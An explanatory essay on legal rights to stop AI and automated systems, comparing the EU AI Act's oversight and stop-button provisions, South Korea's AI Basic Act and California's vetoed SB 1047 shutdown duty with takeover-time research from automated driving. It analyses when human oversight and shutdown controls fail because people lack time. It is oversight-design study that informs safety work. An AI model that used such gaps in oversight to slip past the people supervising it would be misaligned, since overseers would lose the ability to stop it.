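# Legal rights to stop AI systems and the time people need to use them

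## The question and how to test it

Rules for cars, factory machines and AI products all give people some power to interrupt or stop an automated system while it is running. An *intervention right* is a legal power to override, interrupt or stop an automated system, or a design duty that creates such a power. Whether a person can use this right before harm happens depends largely on how much time they have.

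Suppose a supervisor sits in the front passenger seat of a driverless taxi on trial in a city, with her thumb on a stop button and full authority to press it. At a junction, the software misreads the lane markings and steers the car towards oncoming traffic, and three seconds later it hits a van. The supervisor sees the car drift but needs a moment to work out that it isn't just lining up for a turn, and she presses the button as the two vehicles meet. She has the right to stop the car throughout, but three seconds is too little time for her to prevent the crash.

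The case is invented but plausible. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a "safety monitor" in the front seat. Fortune (2025) described a passenger's video in which one of the cars hesitated at an intersection, entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic and crossed a double yellow line. Fortune mentions a honk but no collision, and a video like this can't show whether the monitor could have prevented the manoeuvre or saw any need to. Electrek reported that Tesla had moved the monitor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, away from the steering wheel and pedals.

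### Having the power and being able to use it

A legal power to stop an AI system exists once a rule grants it and somebody installs the button to use it. The EU's AI Act, for example, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, provides for a "stop" button or a similar procedure on high-risk systems. An inspector could check for the button while the machine is idle. The ability to stop the machine in time is harder to inspect. It depends on who is supervising, what goes wrong and how quickly the machine stops, so the same supervisor may be able to use the same button in time for one fault but not for another.

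Engineers make a similar distinction when they classify automated cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, assigns each person in a vehicle a role based on the system's design, regardless of what the person actually does. Someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still classed as the driver. This is a sensible way to sort products, but it does not establish whether the person can do what the design requires.

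An intervention right can still be useful when the supervisor is slow. A stop that comes too late for the van may still protect the cyclist behind it, or prevent the same fault from recurring on the next street. Many automated systems also cause harm over minutes or days, and a stop button may be enough for those. Whether a right works should therefore be judged for a specific harm, by comparing how quickly that harm occurs with how long the supervisor needs to intervene.

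### The vocabulary

People use "override", "interrupt" and "stop" loosely, but the actions differ in ways that can add to the time a person needs. To override a system is to replace its decision with one's own, as when a driver turns the wheel against the automation. To interrupt it is to halt it with the option of resuming, and to stop it is to end the operation. An override usually demands the most of a person, who has to know what to do instead. To stop a system, a person may only need to know that something is wrong. But a stop can leave the machine in a dangerous state, such as a car standing still in a fast lane, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all.

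A person is *in the loop* if the system waits for their approval before it acts. A person is *on the loop* if they supervise a system that acts unless they object, and the *veto window* is the time they have to cancel an action. Slow responses are much more dangerous when the operator is on the loop, because the system goes ahead if they don't object in time instead of waiting for them.

For cars, two of SAE International's six levels of automation matter most. At *Level 2* the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and supervise. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss, counts anyone who has to pay attention as still driving. At *Level 3* the system does all of the driving within set conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway. The user does not have to supervise, but must be ready to take over when the system issues an alert and must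 also notice an obvious breakdown. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having monitored it.

A *takeover request* is the system's call for the person to take over (SAE International calls it a "request to intervene"). *Takeover time* runs from that request, or from a critical event if there is no request, to the person's first control input. The *time budget* is the time between the request and the point at which the system reaches its limit. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of research on these handovers, ends takeover time at the first conscious input, which researchers generally take to be a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent. Other researchers end it earlier, when the person puts their hands on the wheel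 or presses a button. On any of these definitions, the car has barely begun to change course when takeover time ends.

*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is around, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A driver can have both hands on the wheel and very little situation awareness. A *fallback* is what the system does by itself when it reaches a limit or the person does not respond. For a car, the fallback should end in a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that is usually a standstill. SAE International also uses "fallback" for the person's response. The narrower sense is more useful for judging a right to stop, because it identifies what happens if the person does not respond.

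### The test

A person can use an intervention right against a given harm only if the time needed is no longer than the time available. Written out:

**noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + machine response ≤ time available**

The left side is the *time needed*. The *time available* runs from the first perceptible sign of the hazard to the *last useful moment*, the latest point at which a person can still act to prevent the harm.

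Suppose, using made-up figures for the taxi, that the supervisor takes 0.8 seconds to notice the drift, 0.9 to recognise it as an error, 0.3 to decide and 0.4 to press the button. The brakes then need another second to keep the car out of the van's path. The total is 3.4 seconds, but only 3 are available, so the right fails. A warning tone that let her notice the drift half a second sooner would cut the total to 2.9, and the right would narrowly work. The main reason for splitting up the left side is that we couldn't tell from a single total what to fix.

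The sum is a simplification because people overlap these steps. A driver may well have a foot on the brake while still working out what is wrong. Where someone has measured the whole response time, that measurement is a better guide than the sum of separate estimates.

Analysts can easily forget the machine's response time or count it twice. In the taxi example, the three seconds run until the collision, so the time needed includes braking. An analyst who instead measures the time available only up to the last moment when pressing the button would still work has already allowed for braking, and must not add it to the time needed. Response time can also vary with the level of automation. A Level 3 system disengages immediately when the user asks, but SAE International allows systems at Levels 4 and 5, which handle their own fallback, to delay a disengagement that the user has requested.

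Nuclear safety analysts have long made this comparison. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use it to estimate how likely operators are to fail at a task in an emergency. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, adds up the time operators need to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and carry out the action. It then compares the total with the time until the action is "no longer beneficial", for example because the reactor core is already damaged. The total must include the time the plant takes to respond. A cooldown, for instance, is finished only when the reactor reaches the required temperature and pressure, which typically takes much longer than turning the control.

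The NRC starts counting the time available once the operators have acknowledged the cue, which leaves out some of the time they took to notice it. This hardly matters when they have half an hour, but it could decide the result when a person has three seconds. It is safer to start the clock earlier, at the first perceptible sign, and count all of the noticing as part of the time the person needs.

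Neither side of the inequality is really a single number, so the NRC staff work with a probability:

**P(time) = probability that time needed > time available**

In one of their examples, half of all crews finish a task within 20 minutes and 95 per cent within 24, while the time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. If both times follow a lognormal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values), the chance of running out of time is roughly 0.3 per cent. If the medians stay the same but the crews' times have the wider spread that NRC staff offer as a default for control-room actions, the chance rises to between 8 and 9 per cent. The typical crew is as fast as before but the slow crews are slower, so a designer who compared only the medians would miss the added risk.

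Passing the time test doesn't mean that the person will do the right thing. The NRC staff estimate separately the probability of a mistake by people who do have enough time, P(error), and combine the two:

**P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P(error)) × (1 − P(time))**

Time pressure counts towards P(error), because people in a hurry make more mistakes. A right that passes the test with only a tenth of a second to spare is therefore weaker than the pass suggests. Failing the test is more conclusive than passing it, because skill and good judgement can't help once the last useful moment has passed.

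### Why the evidence comes from driving

Applying the test requires figures for the left side, and driving has the best supply of them, in large part because it has been studied so much. Liang and colleagues searched publications from 2010 to 2025 and kept 100 articles on takeovers, six of which were themselves reviews. One of those reviews draws on 520 takeover cases, and a separate study covers 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported.

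Driving experiments also suit the question unusually well. The researcher decides when the hazard appears or the alert sounds, and sensors in the wheel and pedals record the response. The researcher can also vary one thing at a time, such as the traffic or what the driver was doing beforehand, to see how it affects the takeover time. Drivers have been timed more often than most other supervisors of automated systems, and their average takeover times are a few seconds, the same scale as the taxi's error.

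Crash reports are good evidence that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory, but much weaker evidence of how many seconds anybody had to intervene. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* explains that companies that run self-driving cars are supposed to report their crashes to the US road safety regulator. It describes two Tesla crashes in Austin that happened with a safety monitor behind the wheel. Remote human operators were driving the cars at the time, so these crashes are not direct evidence of failed supervision of the self-driving system. Tesla had also asked the regulator to redact parts of its data.

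Even within driving, the figures need some care, because times from simulators can differ substantially from times in real cars. Applying them to other systems is riskier, because they could be too high for some reasons and too low for others.

Most drivers are licensed but have not been trained to supervise automation. Pilots and reactor operators rehearse emergencies, and the NRC staff list recent training and familiarity with the scenario among the factors that affect how long a task takes. Driving data may therefore overstate how long professionals need to respond, at least in emergencies that their training covered.

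The controls, however, may make a supervisor slower than a driver. A driver has used a steering wheel and a brake pedal thousands of times and finds them without looking. The supervisor of a warehouse system or a software agent may have to find the right window, remember which command halts which process and perhaps log in first. The supervisor may also need a colleague's permission, whereas a driver decides alone. The NRC staff count coordination between teams as a separate step and allot time to it.

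The biggest difference between driving and many other automated systems is probably how visible the hazard is. A driver who looks up can usually see the hazard on the road. In many other systems it is a number on a screen or isn't displayed at all. A program that deletes the wrong customer records may give no outward sign until a customer complains. In that case, the first sign comes after the last moment when stopping the program would have helped, so the supervisor has no time to act, however fast they are.

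## What AI laws say about stopping a system

Legislators can't make a supervisor react faster, but they can oblige a designer to leave her enough time. Six questions help to show whether a given legal provision does so:

1. Who holds the power to stop the system?
2. Which systems does the power cover?
3. What triggers it?
4. What must halt?
5. In what state must the system end up?
6. How quickly must this happen?

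Suppose a city required that the safety monitor in a driverless taxi be allowed to stop the car whenever she believes it is driving dangerously, and that the car then be standing still outside the traffic lanes within six seconds. This rule answers all six questions. It may still be a bad rule, since a car that takes six seconds to stop could hit a van three seconds away, but an engineer could test a car against it and a court could tell whether the manufacturer had complied.

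Some of the answers change how much time a person needs. A strict trigger lengthens the time for understanding and deciding, because a monitor who must first establish that there is a fault can't act as soon as one who may stop the car on suspicion. A demanding end state lengthens the machine's response, because a car takes longer to reach the hard shoulder than to stop in its lane.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, clause by clause

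Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a class that the Act defines mainly by what people use a system for. Paragraph 1 of the text, as the European Commission reproduces it, requires a design that people can "effectively" oversee while the system is in use. Paragraph 2 gives the aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. (The *provider* is the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it.)

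Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

The stop button comes in paragraph 4. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

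- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it so as to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it halt in a safe state.

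The list nearly matches the steps on the left side of the time test. Point (a) is largely about noticing, (c) about understanding and (d) about deciding, while (e) covers both the person's action and the machine's response. Automation bias can delay noticing, because people who trust an output have less reason to check it. But Article 14 sets no time limit for any of these steps, and it does not require the provider to compare their total time with how quickly the harm happens.

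The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five points. The provider of software that ranks job applications might argue that a stop button adds little, because a recruiter can ignore the ranking. That argument would be much harder to make for software that controls a power grid. Point (e) joins its two halves with "or", which arguably allows a system that a person can steer but not halt. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such points authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge.

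"Reverse", in point (d), can matter more than "stop". If a bank's software wrongly rejects a loan application, an employee may be able to undo the decision days later. Nobody can reverse a cut made by a surgical robot, so the last useful moment to intervene is before the robot makes it.

Article 14 doesn't define a "safe state" either, and what counts as one depends on the machine. Ranking software is safe as soon as it stops producing rankings. A surgical robot that freezes with an instrument inside a patient may or may not be safe, and withdrawing the instrument before stopping takes time. If the patient could be harmed before the robot reaches its safe state, that time should count as part of the machine's response time.

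There is a decent argument that the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 supplies the missing time limit. If the robot can injure a patient in half a second and the surgeon needs two seconds to stop it, she is hardly overseeing that movement effectively. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lends some support to this reading. It provides for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene" to avoid negative consequences, and such help is of little use after the injury.

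However, paragraph 2 aims to prevent *or minimise* risks, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A manufacturer could therefore deal with the half-second hazard by limiting the robot's force automatically, and leave slower problems to the surgeon. The recital fits this reading, since it also provides for built-in constraints that the system itself can't override.

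The second reading seems more plausible, because the first would rule out any high-risk system with even one hazard that develops faster than its operator can react. Under the second reading, the manufacturer still needs another safeguard against the half-second hazard, because nobody can press a stop button in time.

Paragraph 5 avoids the timing problem for one kind of system, remote biometric identification software such as face recognition. When the software matches someone to a name, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate.

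### A right, a power and a design duty

"Intervention right" is an umbrella term for three different legal arrangements. A *right* in the strict sense is a claim that its holder can enforce against somebody else. A *power* here is the authority to halt a system. A *design duty* obliges a manufacturer to build the system so that somebody can halt it.

The German engineering association VDE, in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), reads Article 14 of the EU AI Act as setting design and information duties for providers and operational duties for deployers. The article doesn't give a surgeon or a patient a personal right to stop a surgical robot.

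The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority can affect how quickly a system is stopped, because an employee without it may have to phone a manager first.

Deployers can organise their staff and resources as they choose when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. Article 26 doesn't limit how many systems one person may watch. Someone watching twenty systems will probably take longer to notice a fault than an equally trained person watching one. A regulator could argue that the overloaded employee lacks the "necessary support", but would have to show this from the facts of the particular case.

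A deployer that uses a system listed in Annex III of the Act to make or help make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, must tell those people that it is doing so. Article 26 does not give them the power to interrupt the system during the decision.

Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay". The decision to suspend is made by an organisation and may well take hours or days, so it mainly protects later patients.

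The EU AI Act sets exact time limits elsewhere. Police who use biometric software to search for a suspect after the event generally need authorisation, and must request it within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop that use "with immediate effect". These limits apply to official procedure, where the same deadline can work for every case. A single limit for the stop button would have to suit both ranking software and surgical robots, which may be one reason why Article 14 has none.

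### When Article 14 applies, and to what

As of December 2026, the duties in Article 14 do not yet apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. Deployers' duties in Article 26 follow the same dates.

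Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A company could therefore start selling a system to private customers in November 2027 and, without significantly changing its design, never have to add the stop function required of a competitor that enters the market a month later.

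Article 14's limited scope matters even more than the dates. The Act sorts AI into four levels of risk, and Article 14 requires human oversight only at the high-risk level. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives examples such as exam scoring, credit scoring, software that sorts CVs, safety components in critical infrastructure and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the Commission's draft, a provider can't take a system out of this class by adding a human supervisor, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

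Many machines that can injure someone within seconds fall outside Article 14. Cars and aircraft come under Section B of the Act's Annex I, which covers products regulated by separate safety laws, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery there too. The Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to these products, but the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes certain technical rules under the separate laws. A robotaxi in Europe would therefore have to meet vehicle rules rather than Article 14.

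The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it doesn't cover air-defence missiles. Annex III includes credit scoring but not securities trading, for which financial regulators have their own kill-switch rules. Article 14 covers a software agent only if its intended use is high-risk, for example if a company offers it to screen job applicants. An agent that manages somebody's files usually isn't covered, even if it can delete them quickly.

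Two further changes narrow the coverage of regulated products. AI used only for convenience, user assistance or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Commission may also limit the application of Article 14 to certain products where another EU product law already gives equal or better protection. It must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. For some manufacturers, the duty to provide a stop function may then come from product law instead.

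### What the draft standard says about response time

Engineers usually look to technical standards for the detail that a law leaves out. In the EU, a product that follows a *harmonised standard*, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The standards for high-risk AI are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

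The draft standard that bears on Article 14 is prEN 18229-3, on human oversight. The German standards institute, DIN, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. Unlike Article 14, the draft has a separate heading for response time, "Reaction timeframe".

The table of contents from DIN places this clause after one on identifying risk scenarios and before one on selecting and documenting oversight measures. That order suggests the provider should work out what could go wrong and how quickly someone would have to react before choosing the kind of oversight, which is sensible. The next clause is headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters evidently expect that a person sometimes can't step in soon enough.

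The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review can correct a bad credit decision but comes too late to prevent a collision. An alert helps people notice a fault, whereas a person who monitors continuously may have to spot it unaided.

The draft's headings don't give a time in seconds, and a universal figure would be surprising because the draft covers many kinds of system. *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the draft from the British standards body BSI, describes it as not specific to any sector. A more realistic standard would require each provider to work out a reaction time for each hazard and show how it did so. An inspector could then check that time against tests with real operators. If the final standard let providers state a time without such evidence, it would add little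 to the word "effectively".

Changes to the draft may also have to wait. To speed up AI standards, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result in the public enquiry. The bodies then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If they use this route for the oversight standard, the first edition could come out without a stricter rule on reaction times, even if someone asked for one in September 2026.

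The Commission could fill some of the gap. The amended Act directs it to issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. These would help providers and inspectors interpret "effectively", though they wouldn't bind the Court of Justice.

### South Korea and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. It covers "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk class. The listed areas include student assessment, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, and the government can add by decree other areas that significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights.

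Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* describes the duty as "human management and supervision" of high-impact AI, one of five measures that operators must take. The law firm Cooley, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), describes it as a mechanism for human intervention and supervision. The difference matters because someone can supervise a system by reading its reports once a week, while intervention implies at least some ability to change what it does. Neither description mentions a stop button, a safe state or a time limit.

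The Act leaves the detail to lower-ranking rules. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a hierarchy in which a decree implements the duties, ministerial notices explain how to comply, and non-binding guidelines add methods and checklists. One of these could set a response time for a particular kind of system. If only the guidelines set it, an operator who responded too late would not automatically have broken the law.

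California's legislature took a different approach in Senate Bill 1047, which it passed in 2024. The bill covered developers of the most expensive AI models, chiefly those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Senate Bill 53, the advanced AI law he signed a year later, focuses on transparency and incident reporting and has no equivalent shutdown requirement.

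The vetoed bill was much more exact than Article 14 about what must halt. It defined a full shutdown as ending the model's training and the operation of the model and all its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. This would have excluded copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own computers. Under Article 14, "the system" must halt, and people could disagree about whether this includes, for example, a task that the system has already handed to another program.

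The bill would have made developers describe in a written safety protocol the conditions under which they would shut a model down. Nobody outside the company would have needed to agree to those conditions in advance. The bill did not define a safe end state, but developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Disruption is a real problem if hospitals or power companies depend on the model, and assessing that risk could take much longer than starting the shutdown.

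"Promptly" is the closest any of these stop duties comes to setting a response time. It would probably rule out a shutdown procedure that takes a week for no good reason. But it doesn't specify whether ten seconds or ten minutes would be fast enough, which would depend on what the model was doing at the time.

Newsom's main objection, which concerned the second of the six questions, was that the bill singled out models by cost and size without considering whether anyone was using them in risky settings. That is a fair point when judging response times, because the time available depends much more on what a system controls than on how much computing went into training it. The bill's supporters could reply that a very capable model may be dangerous in settings that nobody has listed, and that a developer needs a way to shut it down before regulators catch up.

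South Korea uses the same computing figure, 10²⁶ operations, to define a class of "high-performance" AI that is separate from the high-impact class. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the high-performance class has its own safety duties and that a system can belong to both classes. The duty of human supervision applies to high-impact systems, so it depends on where people use the system.

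The table compares the four provisions on the six questions. For South Korea, it covers only the duty in the Act, not the rules made under it.

| | EU, Article 14(4)(e) | EU, Article 26(5) | South Korea, AI Basic Act | California, SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the power?** | People whom the deployer assigns to oversight; the provider must make a stop possible | The deployer, which has a duty to suspend use | The operator, which must arrange human supervision | The developer |
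| **Over which systems?** | High-risk AI, with cars, aircraft and machinery under separate laws | The same | High-impact AI in listed areas | Very large, expensive AI models |
| **What triggers it?** | No fixed trigger; the overseer judges | Reason to think that use as instructed may present a risk | Not specified | Conditions in the developer's own safety protocol |
| **What must halt?** | "The system" | Use of the system | Not specified | Training, the model and its derivatives, where the developer controls them |
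| **In what end state?** | A "safe state", not defined | Out of use | Not specified | Not defined; the developer must consider disruption to critical infrastructure |
| **Within what time?** | No limit | No number; "without undue delay" for informing others | No limit | "Promptly" |
| **Status in December 2026** | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Same dates | In force since 22 January 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 |

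## How long people take to act after an alert

None of these stop duties sets a limit in seconds, so anyone applying the time test needs measurements of how quickly people act after an alert. Most of those measurements come from takeover experiments.

### What a takeover experiment records

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested 57 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while the driver did a memory task that required tracking a blue box on a screen. After 30 to 60 seconds, at a moment the driver couldn't predict, the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" A crash blocked the lane seven seconds ahead. The driver had to stop the task, take control and steer into the left lane. Each driver did this nine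 times, with different amounts of traffic and easier or harder versions of the task.

Takeover time runs from the alert to the driver's first control input, so it includes only the understanding and deciding that happen before that input. A driver who swerves into the next lane without checking it can therefore have a very short takeover time. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing more to avoid a collision.

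Recordings from real roads also show that danger can grow after the driver has taken control. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied drivers who took over from Level 2 systems. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time left before a collision at the current closing speed reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, this time was shortest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, on average. Some further narrowing is almost inevitable, because Wang and Zhou selected cases in which the gap was already shrinking and braking takes time to build up. But an analyst who counts only takeover time could easily underestimate the time needed by a second.

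Measured takeover time also depends on which action the researcher counts as the end of the response. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, timed each step of the response on a Swedish test track. Volvo employees sat at the wheel of a car that seemed to drive itself, while a hidden driver controlled it from the back seat. After the alert, the 33 drivers in this part of the experiment took an average of 0.8 seconds to look at the display and 2.7 seconds to put a hand on the wheel. Switching off the automation took 4.4 seconds in one group and 5.0 in the other.

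These drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds to switch off the automation. Two of the slowest pressed too briefly or missed the buttons and had to try again. Another had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook, so she had to rearrange herself first. These delays had little to do with reaction speed, so people designing stop buttons could learn from them.

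### The average and what changes it

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies provided 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers under each set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. One of the shortest, 0.87 seconds, came from drivers who only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared.

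The figure of 2.72 seconds is probably too low for some purposes. The averages exclude drivers who never reacted, the people a safety engineer should worry about most. Many participants also had some practice because they took over several times in the same experiment. On the other hand, nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may respond less urgently because they are in no danger.

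Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments to find out what speeds people up or slows them down. The table gives the average differences.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---:|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
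| Visual task with the hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the alert | −0.54 s |
| An alert instead of no alert | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual alert | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the others.

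Drivers using phones take longer to act after an alert, partly because they have to move their arms. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this movement took longer than perceiving and processing the alert. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, found that tasks occupying the eyes and mind lengthened takeover time, and more so when they also occupied the hands.

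Age had no consistent effect, which is surprising because reactions generally slow with age. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by being more cautious and less absorbed in other tasks.

Practice is especially relevant to stop buttons because a supervisor may work for years before she needs one. Her first real emergency will then be like a driver's first takeover in an experiment, not the second. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers over inventing new kinds of alert, which they expect to bring only small gains. A company could likewise have its supervisors practise stopping the system.

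### Working out a prediction

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model that estimates the effect of each condition while holding the others constant. It predicts the natural logarithm of the average takeover time, starting from 1.0620 and adding a coefficient for each condition that applies. In the baseline case, a driver in a Level 3 car has her hands free and is looking at something other than the road when an audible alert warns of an immediate risk of collision. No other road users affect her response.

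| Term | Coefficient |
|---|---:|
| Starting value | 1.0620 |
| Level 3 automation or higher | +0.2850 |
| Audible alert | −0.2129 |
| Visual task | +0.0975 |
| High urgency | −0.4658 |
| **Total** | **0.7658** |

To turn the total back into seconds, we raise the constant *e* (about 2.718) to that power:

**takeover time = e^0.766 ≈ 2.15 seconds**

If the driver is holding a device, the model adds 0.2310, for a total of 0.9968. The predicted time is then e^0.9968, or about 2.71 seconds.

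Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying times, so the device makes the response about 26 per cent longer in any situation. The delay is 0.56 seconds in this emergency, but would be about 0.89 seconds in a situation with little urgency and a baseline of 3.43 seconds. The 1.33 seconds in the earlier table is an average across experiments with different baselines, so it can't simply be added to the prediction of 2.15 seconds. If the driver with the device must also watch other traffic, the model multiplies the time by another 1.20, which brings it to 3.25 seconds.

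The model predicts the average response time of a group, and some drivers will be much slower. It also leaves out factors that differed between the experiments, such as the speed of the car, the loudness of the alert and whether the drivers were tired. It is more useful for comparing two designs than for guaranteeing that a particular person will respond within 2.15 seconds.

### Why people are slower when they have more time

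Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, two researchers at the University of Southampton, reviewed 25 takeover studies. As Zhang and colleagues report, the average takeover times for the most common time budgets were:

| Time budget | Average takeover time |
|---:|---:|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

Drivers tend to take control more slowly when an obstacle is further away. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between a driver's *ability* to intervene quickly and her *motivation* to do so. A driver with time to spare is no less capable, but she may check the mirrors or adjust her seat before taking control, which is often sensible.

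The time a person takes to respond depends partly on the time she has, which also complicates the time test. Someone who responds 20 seconds into a 60-second countdown may well have been able to respond in four. An analyst who entered 20 seconds as the time needed would reject a stop button that could work in an emergency. An analyst could also make the opposite mistake, by taking a very fast response from an emergency experiment and assuming that the driver had time to do everything properly. In some studies, drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

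According to Claims Journal, Eriksson and Stanton also ran an experiment without an emergency, in which they asked 26 people to take over at 70 mph in a simulator under normal motorway conditions. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and those who had been doing another task took longer. The longest time shows that carmakers can't assume an unhurried driver will respond promptly just because most people can, though it doesn't show that anyone needed 25.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton warned against using emergency data to design routine handovers, since drivers who feel rushed might swerve or brake harshly unnecessarily.

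Giving people more time slows their response only up to a point. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier review's estimate that each additional second of time budget adds 0.27 seconds to takeover time. At that rate, extending the budget from 9 to 18 seconds should have added about 2.4 seconds on their test track. The difference was about 0.6 seconds, and their data were also compatible with no difference. Drivers may have responded to the six-second countdown for switching off the automation, which both groups saw, since they couldn't know how far away the obstacle was.

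The extra time still helped. All the drivers avoided the obstacle, a balloon shaped like a car, but those with 18 seconds had a peak sideways acceleration about 40 per cent lower than those with 9. The 18-second group took just as long to switch off the automation, if not slightly longer, but had more time left to steer smoothly.

When drivers take longer on average to take over, their individual times also tend to vary more, so some may be very slow. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average takeover time and its standard deviation, a measure of how much individual times vary. The standard deviation was only 0.24 seconds in the stop-sign experiment, compared with 9.3 seconds in the experiment with the 60-second countdown. The likely explanation is that reaction speed has a physical limit, and in an emergency most people respond fairly close to that limit. When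 there is no hurry, one driver takes over immediately while another finishes reading the page.

### Why no single time budget is enough

In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues advise against designing a time budget around the average driver. Takeover times are usually *right-skewed*, meaning that most are fairly short but a few are very long. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* reports an average of 3.98 seconds in its experiment, with responses ranging from 1.10 to 16.30 seconds. The accident researchers of Germany's insurers tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. After a highly distracting drive, it took 7 to 8 seconds for 90 per cent of them to switch off the automation, according to UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*.

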